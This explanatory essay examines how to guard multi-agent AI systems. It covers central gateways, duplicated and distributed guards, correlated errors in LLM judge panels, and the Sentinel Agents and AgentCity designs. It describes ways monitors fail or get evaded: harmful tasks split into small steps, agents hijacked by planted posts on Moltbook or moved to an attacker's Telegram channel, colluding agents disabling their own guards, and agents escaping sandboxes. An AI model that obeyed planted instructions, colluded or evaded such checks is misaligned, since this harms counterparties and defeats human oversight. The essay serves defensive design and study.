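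As with false alarms, a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how often this happens. The researchers gave harmful tasks to teams of agents and recorded whether the planner, which divides up the work, or another agent stopped the task. The agents' own refusals were the only protection, and all agents in the main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

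The table compares two frameworks, Magentic-One and LangGraph, on three benchmarks. AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests, SafeArena contains harmful tasks on websites, and RedCode tests risky code. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark | Framework | Stopped by the planner | Stopped by another agent | Share of the remaining tasks that other agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
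| AgentHarm | Magentic-One | 3.5% | 52.0% | 54% |
| AgentHarm | LangGraph | 78.7% | 4.7% | 22% |
| SafeArena | Magentic-One | 3.1% | 30.5% | 31% |
| SafeArena | LangGraph | 52.4% | 15.6% | 33% |
| RedCode | Magentic-One | 3.3% | 9.0% | 9% |
| RedCode | LangGraph | 4.3% | 13.6% | 14% |

The other agents usually stopped less than a third of what the planner had let through. The 54% figure is partly misleading because Magentic-One's planner sometimes refused to make a plan, but the system had no instruction to stop and passed the task on anyway. Some of those tasks therefore count as stopped by another agent even though the planner had already objected.

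A second content check may add little protection. If the first check misses 1% of violations and the second independently misses 1%, only 0.01% get past both. But if the second catches only 22% of what the first missed, as in the second row, 0.78% get through. This is only an illustration, because the 22% figure describes agents that refuse requests, which are not the same as guards.

With a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, the Magentic-One planner stopped no AgentHarm tasks, but the other agents stopped 82% of them. On RedCode, the planner stopped nothing in any framework, and the other agents stopped at most 10% of tasks. Downstream agents can therefore compensate for a weak planner on one kind of attack but not on another.

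Splitting a task can also hide its purpose. Magentic-One's planner gives its browsing agent one small step at a time, such as opening a website or clicking a button. No agent objected in 66% of the SafeArena tasks with Magentic-One, compared with 30% with LangGraph, whose planner hands over larger parts of a task. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the small steps, which don't show the browsing agent what they are for. The frameworks also differ in how they plan and present information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting.

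Some unchallenged tasks failed. Magentic-One completed 34% of the harmful SafeArena tasks and LangGraph completed 17%. Two decentralised teams, whose agents had more of the context, completed 16% and 18%. But one of those teams completed 66% of the AgentHarm tasks, compared with 29% for Magentic-One, so decentralisation did not make agents safer in general.

Like the browsing agent, a gateway that inspects one message at a time sees only part of the exchange. The agents that Patil and colleagues tested had a similar limitation, since each held only part of a secret. Giving the gateway the original task and the earlier messages would help, but it would also put more private information in one place.

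### What the operator can do with the position

The content check has to read every note, so its operator can read them too. Suppose the operator also runs its own coffee-buying agent. If a note suggests that the importer would accept 200 dollars a sack instead of 210, that agent could offer 200 and save 400 dollars on forty sacks. A rule against leaking prices to other traders would not protect the importer here, because the operator is the one enforcing it.

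Audit records add to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues note in their threat analysis that records of approvals can reveal how a company sets prices and what it looks for when it investigates fraud. The operator could keep the time, rule and verdict for each message, together with a hash of the text, and delete the text itself after a month. The hash has to include a secret random number, because otherwise anyone with the records could hash every likely price until one matched.

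An operator can also use the guard against rivals without banning them. If the content check refuses 3% of a rival's harmless messages instead of the usual 1%, a rival that sends 100 messages a day has three refused instead of one, and could easily blame its agent's writing style. Over a month, it has about 90 refusals instead of 30. That difference is too large to be chance, but the rival would notice it only if it could compare its rate with other traders' rates. An outside auditor could then run a sample of the refused messages through the check under another trader's name to see whether they pass. The operator could also delay a rival's offers by two seconds and let its own agent act first. This would cause no refusals, so an audit has to cover delays as well.

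Lock-in arises when leaving costs a trader more than staying under bad terms. If a trader's good record is worth 4,000 dollars in future business and can't be taken elsewhere, the operator can raise the fee by nearly 4,000 dollars before the trader would save money by leaving. Across 100 such traders, that is almost 400,000 dollars. Companies that rent their guard from a supplier face a similar problem when their policies are written in a format that only one gateway can run. Traders would lose less by leaving if they could take signed records with them and other marketplaces accepted those records.

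These examples follow from the operator's incentives and are not documented cases. When one company owns all the agents, exclusion and fees matter less, but the guard still lets the company's staff read whatever the agents write.

### One guard or a hundred

The main reply to these concerns is that one accountable guard is easier to audit and correct than many. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence for large groups of agents, keeps a shared list of attack patterns in a central registry. When someone adds a pattern found at one agent, the system enforces it for all agents. Cloudflare also relied on central distribution to recover. The system that had spread the faulty file delivered the correct one, and most traffic was flowing again within minutes.

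Weng and colleagues' findings support this reply by showing how uneven scattered checks can be. Of the places they examined, 82% had coded checks both before and after the call to the model, but only 5.3% met all the requirements they had derived. In 28 of the 40 systems, some check covered the main path through the program but missed another path. The researchers wrote fixes that stopped the original exploit for all 38 weaknesses they had triggered, but the weaknesses were spread over 19 systems, and each needed its own patch.

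Suppose every guard has a 1% chance of a serious mistake in its settings. If each of the 100 traders has its own guard and the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one trader is exposed. With one central guard, the chance is 1%, but all 100 traders are exposed at once. The average number of exposed traders is one in both cases. An attacker who needs a single weak trader, for instance to start a self-spreading message, has a better chance against separate guards. A company that could repay one client but not a hundred would still prefer separate guards. Running copies of the central guard would not change these odds as long as they all load the same policy.

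Being easier to audit also helps only if an outsider can do the audit. After the compromise, LiteLLM hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate how its software is built and published. It also published digital fingerprints of the releases it had verified, which users can compare with their own copies. The marketplace's traders have no copy of the gateway, so they would have to rely on the operator's figures or on an auditor with access to the code and logs.

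## Can the guard be distributed without losing its guarantees?

A single gateway that works 99.9% of the time leaves about 3,650 of the marketplace's messages a year without a working guard. The company could run a second gateway, put a small guard beside every agent, or have several guards vote on each message. Each option removes a single point of failure but usually leaves another.

### Copies of the same guard

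If two copies fail independently, both are down for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or one millionth of the time, which reduces the yearly exposure to about 4 messages.

Copies rarely fail independently, because they tend to run the same software, load the same policy and use the same login system. Engineers call a fault that stops several components at once a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each copy's failures also stop the other. Those shared failures alone would still expose about 365 messages a year, and a third copy would not help because the same faults would stop it too. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the number of exposed messages to about 40 a year. To do that, the company could run the copies in different places and load each new policy on one copy first. Cloudflare's faulty file reached its whole network, so adding machines that loaded the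 same file would not have helped.

Copies can also give an attacker more targets. If either of two gateways can approve a message, taking over one of them is enough. Requiring both to approve fixes this, but then either gateway's failure stops trade. The table assumes that failures are independent, and that an attacker has a separate 1% chance each year of taking over each copy:

| Arrangement | Messages a year that no guard can approve | Chance that an attacker can approve anything |
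|---|---|---|
| One gateway | 3,650 | 1% |
| Two copies, either can approve | 4 | 2% |
| Two copies, both must approve | 7,300 | 0.01% |
| Three copies, two must approve | 11 | 0.03% |

Requiring two approvals out of three gives most of both benefits, but something has to count them. If one program does the counting, an attacker can take over that program instead. It is safer for each copy of the guard to sign its approval and for the buyer's own software to reject any offer without two valid signatures.

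### A guard beside every agent

If each trader has its own sidecar, no message waits in a shared queue, and a crashed guard affects one trader instead of 100. The company writes the policy once and the control plane sends it to every guard, as in Bellovin's distributed firewall.

If the control plane goes down, the guards can keep enforcing the last policy they received. Trade continues, but the company can't notify the guards that it has excluded an agent or that someone has stolen a key. It could issue each agent a certificate that expires after an hour, so that an excluded agent loses access within the hour even if no guard is notified. But then any outage of more than an hour stops every trader. If an attacker takes over the control plane, all 100 guards enforce the attacker's policy, just as a compromised central gateway would.

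A sidecar guard runs on the same machine as its agent, so an agent that gains control of the machine can switch the guard off. The receiving agent's guard should therefore repeat the check. A forbidden message then gets through only if both guards have failed. This protects an honest buyer from a hijacked seller, but it does not stop two traders colluding to fix prices, because each could disable its own guard. To guard against collusion, the company has to control the machines or the network between them.

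### Limits that several guards share

Rules about a single message keep their guarantees when the company distributes them, because any guard can verify a signature or compare an offer with the template. An agent's own quota can also be enforced, as long as all of its messages pass through the same guard.

Totals are harder. Suppose four gateways share the traffic and an agent may send 60 messages a minute. If each gateway keeps its own count, the agent can send 60 through each, for a total of 240. The company can restore the limit in several ways:

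| Method | Most messages per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each gateway counts alone | 240 | The limit does not hold |
| All gateways use one counter | 60 | Every message waits for the counter, which can fail |
| Each gateway gets a fixed quarter | 60 | An agent that uses only one gateway gets 15 |
| Gateways take permissions from the counter in batches of five | 60 | Up to 12 permissions can sit unused at other gateways |

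Issuing permissions in batches cuts requests to the counter by about four fifths. If the counter fails, each gateway can use up the permissions it holds, but then it must refuse messages or risk exceeding the limit, because it has no information about what the others have admitted. Giving each gateway a fixed quarter of the limit avoids this problem, since the gateways never need to communicate, but it wastes the most capacity.

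One-time approvals need the same coordination. KedgeFlow's gateway records each used allowance in a shared database. Two gateways with separate databases could each accept the same allowance once, which would break the guarantee of at most one attempt.

### Several judges, similar mistakes

For the content check, several guards might also give better verdicts than one. Suppose three models each miss 10% of the notes that leak a price, and the gateway refuses a note when at least two of them object. If the models err independently, the chance that at least two miss the same leak is

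3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If they always miss the same leaks, the panel misses 10%, no better than one model and three times as expensive.

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. *φ* is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

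In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

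All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included pairs that people disagreed on.

Choosing models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a company that picks the best available models for its panel may also get more shared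 errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Other tests also found correlated errors among models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

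None of these studies measured verdicts on attacks, so the correlation for a marketplace guard could be higher or lower. The company can estimate it by sending every model the same test violations and comparing which ones each misses.

As an illustration, suppose that three equally good judges have a correlation of 0.39 because they share a single verdict on 39% of messages and decide independently on the rest. Each misses 10% of leaks and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages:

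| Rule for refusing | Leaks missed, independent judges | Leaks missed, correlated judges | Harmless messages refused, independent judges | Harmless messages refused, correlated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three object | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Any of three objects | 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Even with correlated judges, majority voting here nearly halves the missed leaks and more than halves the wrong refusals. But the gain can disappear if the judges differ in quality, because weaker judges can outvote the best one. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% in the main test, against 71.8% for its best member, and did worse than the best member in two further tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.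 At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

These rates describe ordinary errors, and a persistent attacker who searches for wordings that all three judges miss would do better.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself. In a conceptual paper without experiments, Bisconti and colleagues raise the same concern about supervisor models and recommend different kinds of evidence, several ways of observing the system, and separate authority for each supervisor.

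### Agreement when one guard lies

Guards that keep a joint record, for example of which traders are suspended, have to agree on it even if an attacker controls some of them. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, showed that an honest majority is not enough for this. If participants cannot sign their messages, agreement despite *f* participants that behave arbitrarily requires at least

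3*f* + 1 participants in total.

Three guards can fail to agree if one of them may be lying. Suppose guard A tells B and C whether a trader is suspended, and B and C then compare what they received. B received "suspended" from A, but C reports that A said "active". B can't tell whether A sent different messages or C is lying. B has to accept A's message, since A may be honest. But if A is the liar, C accepts A's message for the same reason, so B records the trader as suspended and C records the trader as active.

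A fourth guard, D, solves this. B, C and D tell each other what A said, and each goes with the majority. If A lied, all three have the same set of reports and reach the same result. If C lied, the reports from B and D outweigh the false one. Tolerating two liars takes seven guards, and 100 guards can tolerate 33.

Signatures reduce the number of guards needed. C cannot forge A's signature, so if B obtains two contradictory statements signed by A, it has proof that A lied. Three guards can then tolerate one liar, as long as messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no known limit, the other guards cannot tell a silent liar from a slow honest guard, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that 3*f* + 1 guards are again needed, even with signatures.

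Guards can agree on a wrong verdict. If four honest guards run the same content model and it classifies a veiled price hint as small talk, all four will record the message as harmless. The protocol guarantees only that their records match. This is useful for facts such as a count, a suspension or a policy version, but it does not make judgements about meaning more accurate. The protocol also needs a fixed list of participants, since a Sybil attack could otherwise push the share of hostile guards above a third.

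### Sentinel Agents

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) separates detection from decisions. Sentinels monitor messages and can be placed beside individual agents, at a gateway, or as listeners on all traffic. A Coordinator sends them detection rules and thresholds, receives their alerts, and decides whether to quarantine an agent.

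Gosmar and Dahl tested a listening Sentinel on 1,000 synthetic messages from a travel-planning scenario, half of them attacks. The Sentinel combined four text patterns, a check for suspicious behaviour such as bursts of messages or repeated probing, and a small language model, Gemma 4 12B.

| How the Sentinel decides | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 26.0% | 10.0% |
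| Behaviour check alone | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Language model alone | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Any of the three flags the message | 83.8% | 16.8% |
| At least two of the three agree | 31.6% | 4.6% |
| Two precise patterns first, then the model | 83.8% | 11.4% |

The majority vote missed more than two thirds of the attacks, although its members were quite different from one another. The patterns matched only easy attacks, and the behaviour check had little to examine because almost every conversation contained a single message. As a result, the model was often outvoted when it was right. A useful vote needs members that each detect most attacks and make different mistakes.

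The test exaggerates the weakness of the other two components, because Gosmar and Dahl largely defined difficult attacks as ones without the wording that the patterns match. In a separate set of 100 longer conversations, the behaviour check caught 40 of 50 attacks. It also flagged 25 of 50 harmless conversations, including every one in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl suggest giving the check's result to the model or the Coordinator as evidence instead of treating it as a verdict.

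The best combination used two precise patterns to classify the messages they matched and sent all the others to the model. It was no more accurate than the model alone, but it handled 89 of the 1,000 messages without a model call. Each call took about 9.5 seconds on a laptop. Marketplace messages arrive at slightly shorter intervals, so one laptop would fall behind, and the company would need to divide the traffic among several Sentinels.

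Those Sentinels might also need different settings. A second model, Qwen3 8B, caught only 43.4% of attacks with the thresholds used for Gemma. Gosmar and Dahl then chose new thresholds for Qwen on half of the messages and tested them on the other half. On that test half, the new thresholds raised its detection rate from 39.7% to 68.9% and its false-positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. A Coordinator that sent the same threshold to Sentinels with different models would therefore protect some agents much better than others.

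In the prototype, enforcement remains central. The Coordinator keeps the quarantine list, and its relay drops messages from quarantined agents. The demonstration agents also check the list before sending anything, but a hijacked agent could skip this check. All messages pass through one queue in a single program. The tests measured detection by one Sentinel and did not cover collusion, several Sentinels working together, or failure of the Coordinator.

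### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes also distributing the rules and records by putting them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Agents vote on the rules for each task, programs on the ledger enforce them, and people decide on sanctions.

A component called the Guardian can freeze a running task. In the example settings, it does so when an agent's behaviour moves more than two standard deviations from its usual pattern. It also limits tool calls to 40 and messages to 120. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a related proposal, uses the same numbers and applies the tool limit to each agent on each task.

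The two caps are deterministic checks, so any uncompromised copy of the program enforces them identically. The deviation test is anomaly detection with a fixed threshold. Ruan and Zhang give it a false-positive rate of 2.28%, assuming that normal behaviour follows a normal distribution. If the marketplace ran this test 1,000 times a day, about 23 runs would wrongly freeze a task, and each freeze would need a person's attention.

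Ruan and Zhang measure deviation with text embeddings from two companies, OpenAI and Voyage AI, to make the Guardian harder to deceive. They explicitly assume that the two are independent and recommend testing this.

They also have several programs carry out important tasks and compare the results. In their worked example, two of three classifiers must agree, but one producer supplies two of them and so could decide the result alone. The ledger would record the vote correctly without ensuring that the voters were independent.

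Several parts of the design stay central. People set the freeze thresholds, and agents cannot change them. A Registrar links each agent to a human owner, and a Codifier turns approved rules into programs. The analysis assumes both are trustworthy. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the Codifier conflicts with their aim of removing single points of control, because a compromised Codifier could try to hide harmful instructions in a program that the ledger would enforce. They limit its permissions and require a separate, registered service to compile the code. The agents may also share a model provider, in which case a tampered model could affect many agents and the checks on them at once.

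The ledger also lags events by about 0.25 to 6.2 seconds. During that gap, protection depends on a local monitor that runs in the same environment as the software it watches. Malicious software could cause harm and suppress the monitor's stop signal before the ledger recorded anything.

Ruan and Zhang cap hostile agents at one third of the total, in line with the Byzantine result. Their smallest planned test would exceed that cap, with 23 hostile agents out of 65 after a simulated attack. The April 2026 version of the paper gives no results from the main experiments, which were still running, so there is no evidence yet of how often the Guardian catches a misbehaving agent or freezes an honest one.

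### How much the central part has to do

The remaining central parts differ in how often the system needs them. Suppose each one stopped working for a day:

| Design | Central part | Effect of losing it for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one gateway | Shared counter | Gateways have to refuse messages or ignore the common limits |
| Guards beside agents | Policy source | Checks continue, but the company cannot change a rule or revoke a key |
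| Sentinel Agents | Coordinator | Sentinels still raise alerts, but nothing quarantines an agent |
| AgentCity | Registrar | New tasks cannot start, because each begins with an identity check |
| AgentCity | Panel of human adjudicators | Frozen tasks stay frozen |

A part that acts rarely is easier to protect. The marketplace could keep the key that signs its policies on a machine without a network connection and use it only when a rule changes. An attacker on the network could not reach the key, and a day's outage would only delay the next change. The company cannot keep a shared counter or a Coordinator offline, because they have to respond while agents are trading. It can still keep their programs small enough for a team to examine in full, for instance by limiting the counter to adding, subtracting and reporting a number.

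## Who can run a guard when the agents belong to different organisations?

So far, the company that runs the marketplace has owned all 100 traders, so it could route their messages through its gateway, read their records and suspend any of them. Suppose it now admits other firms' agents, and some of those agents later trade with each other outside the marketplace. The same software could still check their messages, but with each change the company has less authority to make anyone use it.

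### Three settings

Reid and colleagues (2026) classify deployments by the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority. A firm moves between these settings by changing where it deploys its agents, regardless of how capable they are.

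| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a choke point? | Yes, if the owner closes all other routes | Yes, if the rules send all traffic through shared infrastructure | Only at each organisation's own boundary |
| Who can operate it? | The owner | The mediator, or an operator the members appoint | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Who can see enough to detect anomalies across agents? | The owner | The operator, or members who pool their records | Nobody by default |
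| Whose sanctions bind? | The owner's | The operator's, within the terms that members accepted | Nobody's, though anyone can refuse to deal |

If a firm's service agent talks only to human customers, the firm governs every agent involved. Once a customer sends an agent instead, the firm is dealing with a program it does not govern, and it may not notice the change.

When other firms' agents join the marketplace, the company still runs the gateway, but its authority to refuse an offer or suspend a key now comes from a contract that each firm agreed to. It can't inspect another firm's model or switch off an agent on another firm's machines. Each firm has full records of its own agents and few of anyone else's. Reid and colleagues suggest that members sign the records of their own agents' actions and link them through a shared identity system, so that investigators can follow events from one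 firm to the next. A signature commits the firm to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened.

Members can also look for anomalies together without giving one operator all their data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. But sharing has to be compulsory when members profit from a violation. For example, if two sellers' agents work together to keep prices high, both sellers gain, so neither has a reason to hand over the evidence.

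The operator also can no longer monitor an agent that leaves the shared infrastructure. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The firm planted instructions that made the agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. A trading agent that agrees to continue a negotiation elsewhere bypasses the marketplace's gateway in the same way.

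### Why monitoring does not carry over

A platform can monitor all its participants because it carries their messages. When two firms' agents contact each other directly over the internet, no operator between them keeps a copy of the messages.

The company could detect the circular coffee trade between three agents inside the marketplace because it has the records of all three sales. If the same trade happened outside the marketplace, each firm would have only its own records. An investigator would have to work out which firms to ask, and those firms could refuse to answer. A voluntary pool of records might not help, because the firms behind the scheme have the least reason to join.

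Reid and colleagues mention possible substitutes, such as monitoring by volunteers and statistical methods that work with partial data. They say these methods are at an early stage, and it is unclear what kind of institution would run them.

Agents also can't rely on conversation to judge whom to trust. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing hidden deceivers won 70% of games against players trying to identify them. Reid and colleagues therefore advise firms to treat every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile. A firm can limit its own agent's tools and spending, and handle incoming text as data instead of instructions. Its guard still works in an open environment but protects only that firm.

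### 506 attempts in three days

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and comment. Reid and colleagues correctly cite 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts there within 72 hours. The figure comes from Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), in which Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam analysed 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January 2026, a little under half of all posts on the site. The 506 attempts were 2.6% of the posts analysed.

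However, it counts attempts, and Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents obeyed. They also do not explain how they identified the 506 posts, so some could be harmless posts that quote an attack. The counts alone do not support the claim in their abstract that the techniques are effective, or Gautam's statement in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that agents "do what they are told".

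One account wrote 60 of the 506 posts, nearly all of them copies of the same request for AI agents reading it to upvote the post and follow another account. Suppose 400 firms each had an agent that complied. Each firm's log would contain one unexplained follow, which few people would investigate. The site's records would show 400 new followers for that account, all of them agents that had just read the same text. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which such an attack appears as a small local anomaly at each organisation.

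Moltbook did have a choke point, because every post went through one site. Riegler and Gautam recommend that the site filter out hidden instructions and commands, limit how fast accounts can post, and flag accounts that post the same text more than three times. The duplicate rule alone would have caught about 56 of that account's posts, or 11% of the 506, so the content filter would have had to catch most of the rest. Even a good filter could have missed some attacks if it checked each post only once, because the site let people edit existing posts without proving who they were, according to a separate disclosure cited by Reid and colleagues.

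Riegler and Gautam could count these posts because they were public and in one place. If agents from different firms had sent each other the same instructions in private messages, no outsider could have counted them.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a larger study of 228,684 Moltbook posts over 17 days, found toxic, manipulative or malicious material in 18.28% of them. That category is much broader than planted instructions, so the higher percentage does not mean that such attacks became more common.

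It is also unclear who controlled the accounts. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one operator can cheaply run or take over many agents and deny owning them. The operator can create the appearance of consensus faster than anyone can verify who is taking part.

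### Identity, revocation and reputation

A firm that meets an unknown agent needs to know who is responsible for it, and two technical standards exist for this. A decentralised identifier is a name that an agent can prove it controls, typically with a private key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that others can check, for example that the agent acts for a particular importer. Reid and colleagues consider both standards mature. But a credential is only as reliable as its signer, and in August 2026 they found no widely trusted issuer for agents. Commercial platforms can vouch for their own agents but have no incentive to vouch for anyone else's. Self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

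*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the law in late 2026. Current technology, such as the Agent2Agent protocol for messages between agents and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, is improving quickly. It can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly granted its authority to act.

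Revocation has to reach everyone who might still accept a credential. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, its owner lowered the limit to $10,000. The agent had checked its authority only at the start and closed a deal above the new limit. A second check before closing would have prevented this. But if an agent is hijacked, its owner can't rely on it to check, so the seller has to learn of the change as well. In an open environment, the issuer has no list of all the sellers who might need to know.

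Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, like the marketplace's one-hour certificates. But renewing credentials hourly for 1.5 million agents, the size of Moltbook's population, would take 36 million renewals a day, or about 417 a second. Credentials that last a day would reduce this to about 17 a second, but a hijacked trader could then have time to send its full daily quota of 200 messages. Reid and colleagues note that frequent renewal also suits long-running agents poorly.

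A reputation system has to withstand fake endorsements. Suppose an agent cheats three firms, which all report it, and its owner then creates 297 other agents to praise it. Its record is now 99% positive. If the system counts each owner only once, the 297 endorsements count as one and the record falls to 25% positive. Reputation systems therefore depend on reliable identities, as penalties do.

Even honest reports about an agent can be distorted when language models summarise them, because the models tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that deals with both this bias and fake accounts. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry in which many institutions would record agents' accuracy, timeliness and incidents. If those records come from agents' reports about each other, agents could still collude to inflate them.

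### Halts across platforms

Suppose an attacker adds harmful instructions to a tool used by agents at dozens of firms. The registry that lists the tool can remove it, but other registries may still have copies, and agents that have already followed the instructions may be active on marketplaces that the registry does not control. If five operators must act to contain the attack, and each has an independent 90% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all five do so is only 59%.

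The necessary methods exist in other fields. Stock exchanges pause trading, software registries withdraw bad releases, and computer emergency teams coordinate their response to attacks. But Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to combine these methods for agents. It is also unclear whether an operator that halted legitimate business would have legal protection.

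Blycha and colleagues mention a newer tool, NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform from September 2026, which can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. The tool helps a firm stop its own agents, but not those of firms that haven't installed it. A halt signal that every platform obeyed would solve that problem, but an attacker who forged it could stop all trade.

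### A market with a register and deposits

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose purpose-built markets for agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task humans routinely do) may first emerge from many specialised agents working together, so safety rules should cover dealings between agents as well as individual agents.

In this design, a central directory links every agent's cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity. Agents get outside data only through vetted gateways. If activity becomes unusually fast or volatile, circuit breakers can raise fees, limit certain agents' requests or pause all non-essential activity. The market can also revoke the credentials of an agent that breaches trust.

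Deposits let the market penalise even a newcomer with no reputation to lose. Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent puts money into escrow, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose the overseer catches 30% of thefts. The deposit then has to exceed $6,667 to deter a trader that cares only about profit from stealing $2,000. At 5% interest, an honest trader would lose about $333 a year while its money was in escrow, and more if the overseer wrongly found it at fault.

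Agents that trade elsewhere avoid these costs. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks could put careful agents at a disadvantage against careless ones, and suggest safety certificates that would let their holders charge higher prices. They also acknowledge that the market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but that every connection allowing this is a potential leak. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the number of actions that need approval.

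The proposal is for future agent networks, and such a market may not develop without deliberate effort. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) assumes that, on the current course, a vast agent economy will emerge by accident, probably with few barriers between it and the human economy.

### Refusal as a sanction

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry not tied to a single market. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, AI systems are legal objects in an independent registry, each linked to one or more identified people or companies. Software checks each agent's actions in real time against machine-readable contracts and other legal instruments, including current law. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and they call revocation a "legal kill switch".

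Counterparties could impose a sanction without a central guard by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. If the coffee importer's agent lost its registration, each buyer's own gateway would check the registry and reject the agent's offers. Buyers would have a reason to check, because they might have nobody to sue if a deal with an unregistered agent went wrong.

An excluded agent could still find buyers. If five of 100 buyers don't check registration, an agent that approaches buyers in random order will need about 17 attempts on average to find one of the five. It could also offer a price low enough that some buyers ignore the missing registration. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. They also list a formal threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

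### One authority or many

Web certificates are a precedent for a shared authority. A browser accepts a website's identity if an authority the browser trusts has vouched for it. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, made certificates free and automatic, and Reid and colleagues attribute its near-universal adoption to this approach.

A shared issuer of agent registrations would give firms one place to identify an agent's owner and learn of revocations. An agent that lost its registration could not move to a more lenient authority. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to bring the parties together.

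Let's Encrypt can use a program to verify that an applicant controls a web address, but verifying who owns an agent may take official documents or other identity checks, which Reid and colleagues consider hard to scale. A single authority would also have the same power over its users as the operator of a central guard, but across every market. Governments would have to agree on who runs the authority and whom it may exclude.

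The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. One industry body might vouch for coffee traders and another for software tools, and each firm would choose which to trust. These bodies could start without a worldwide agreement, and a corrupt one would mainly harm those who relied on it.

Payments already work somewhat like this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. A payment network can refuse a transaction, but the negotiation that led to it doesn't pass through the network.

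With many authorities, however, an agent that one authority expels can apply to another. Suppose ten authorities each have an independent 1% chance of certifying a particular impostor. A firm that accepts a certificate from any of them has a 9.6% chance of being exposed to the impostor. If the firm requires certificates from two authorities, the chance falls to 0.4%, but honest agents have to register twice.

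Web certificates combine the two approaches. Many authorities issue them in a common format, and a few browser makers decide which authorities to trust. No one yet plays a comparable role for agents. The suppliers of popular agent software could take on that role by making their agents refuse to deal with unregistered agents by default, but they would then decide which registries to accept.
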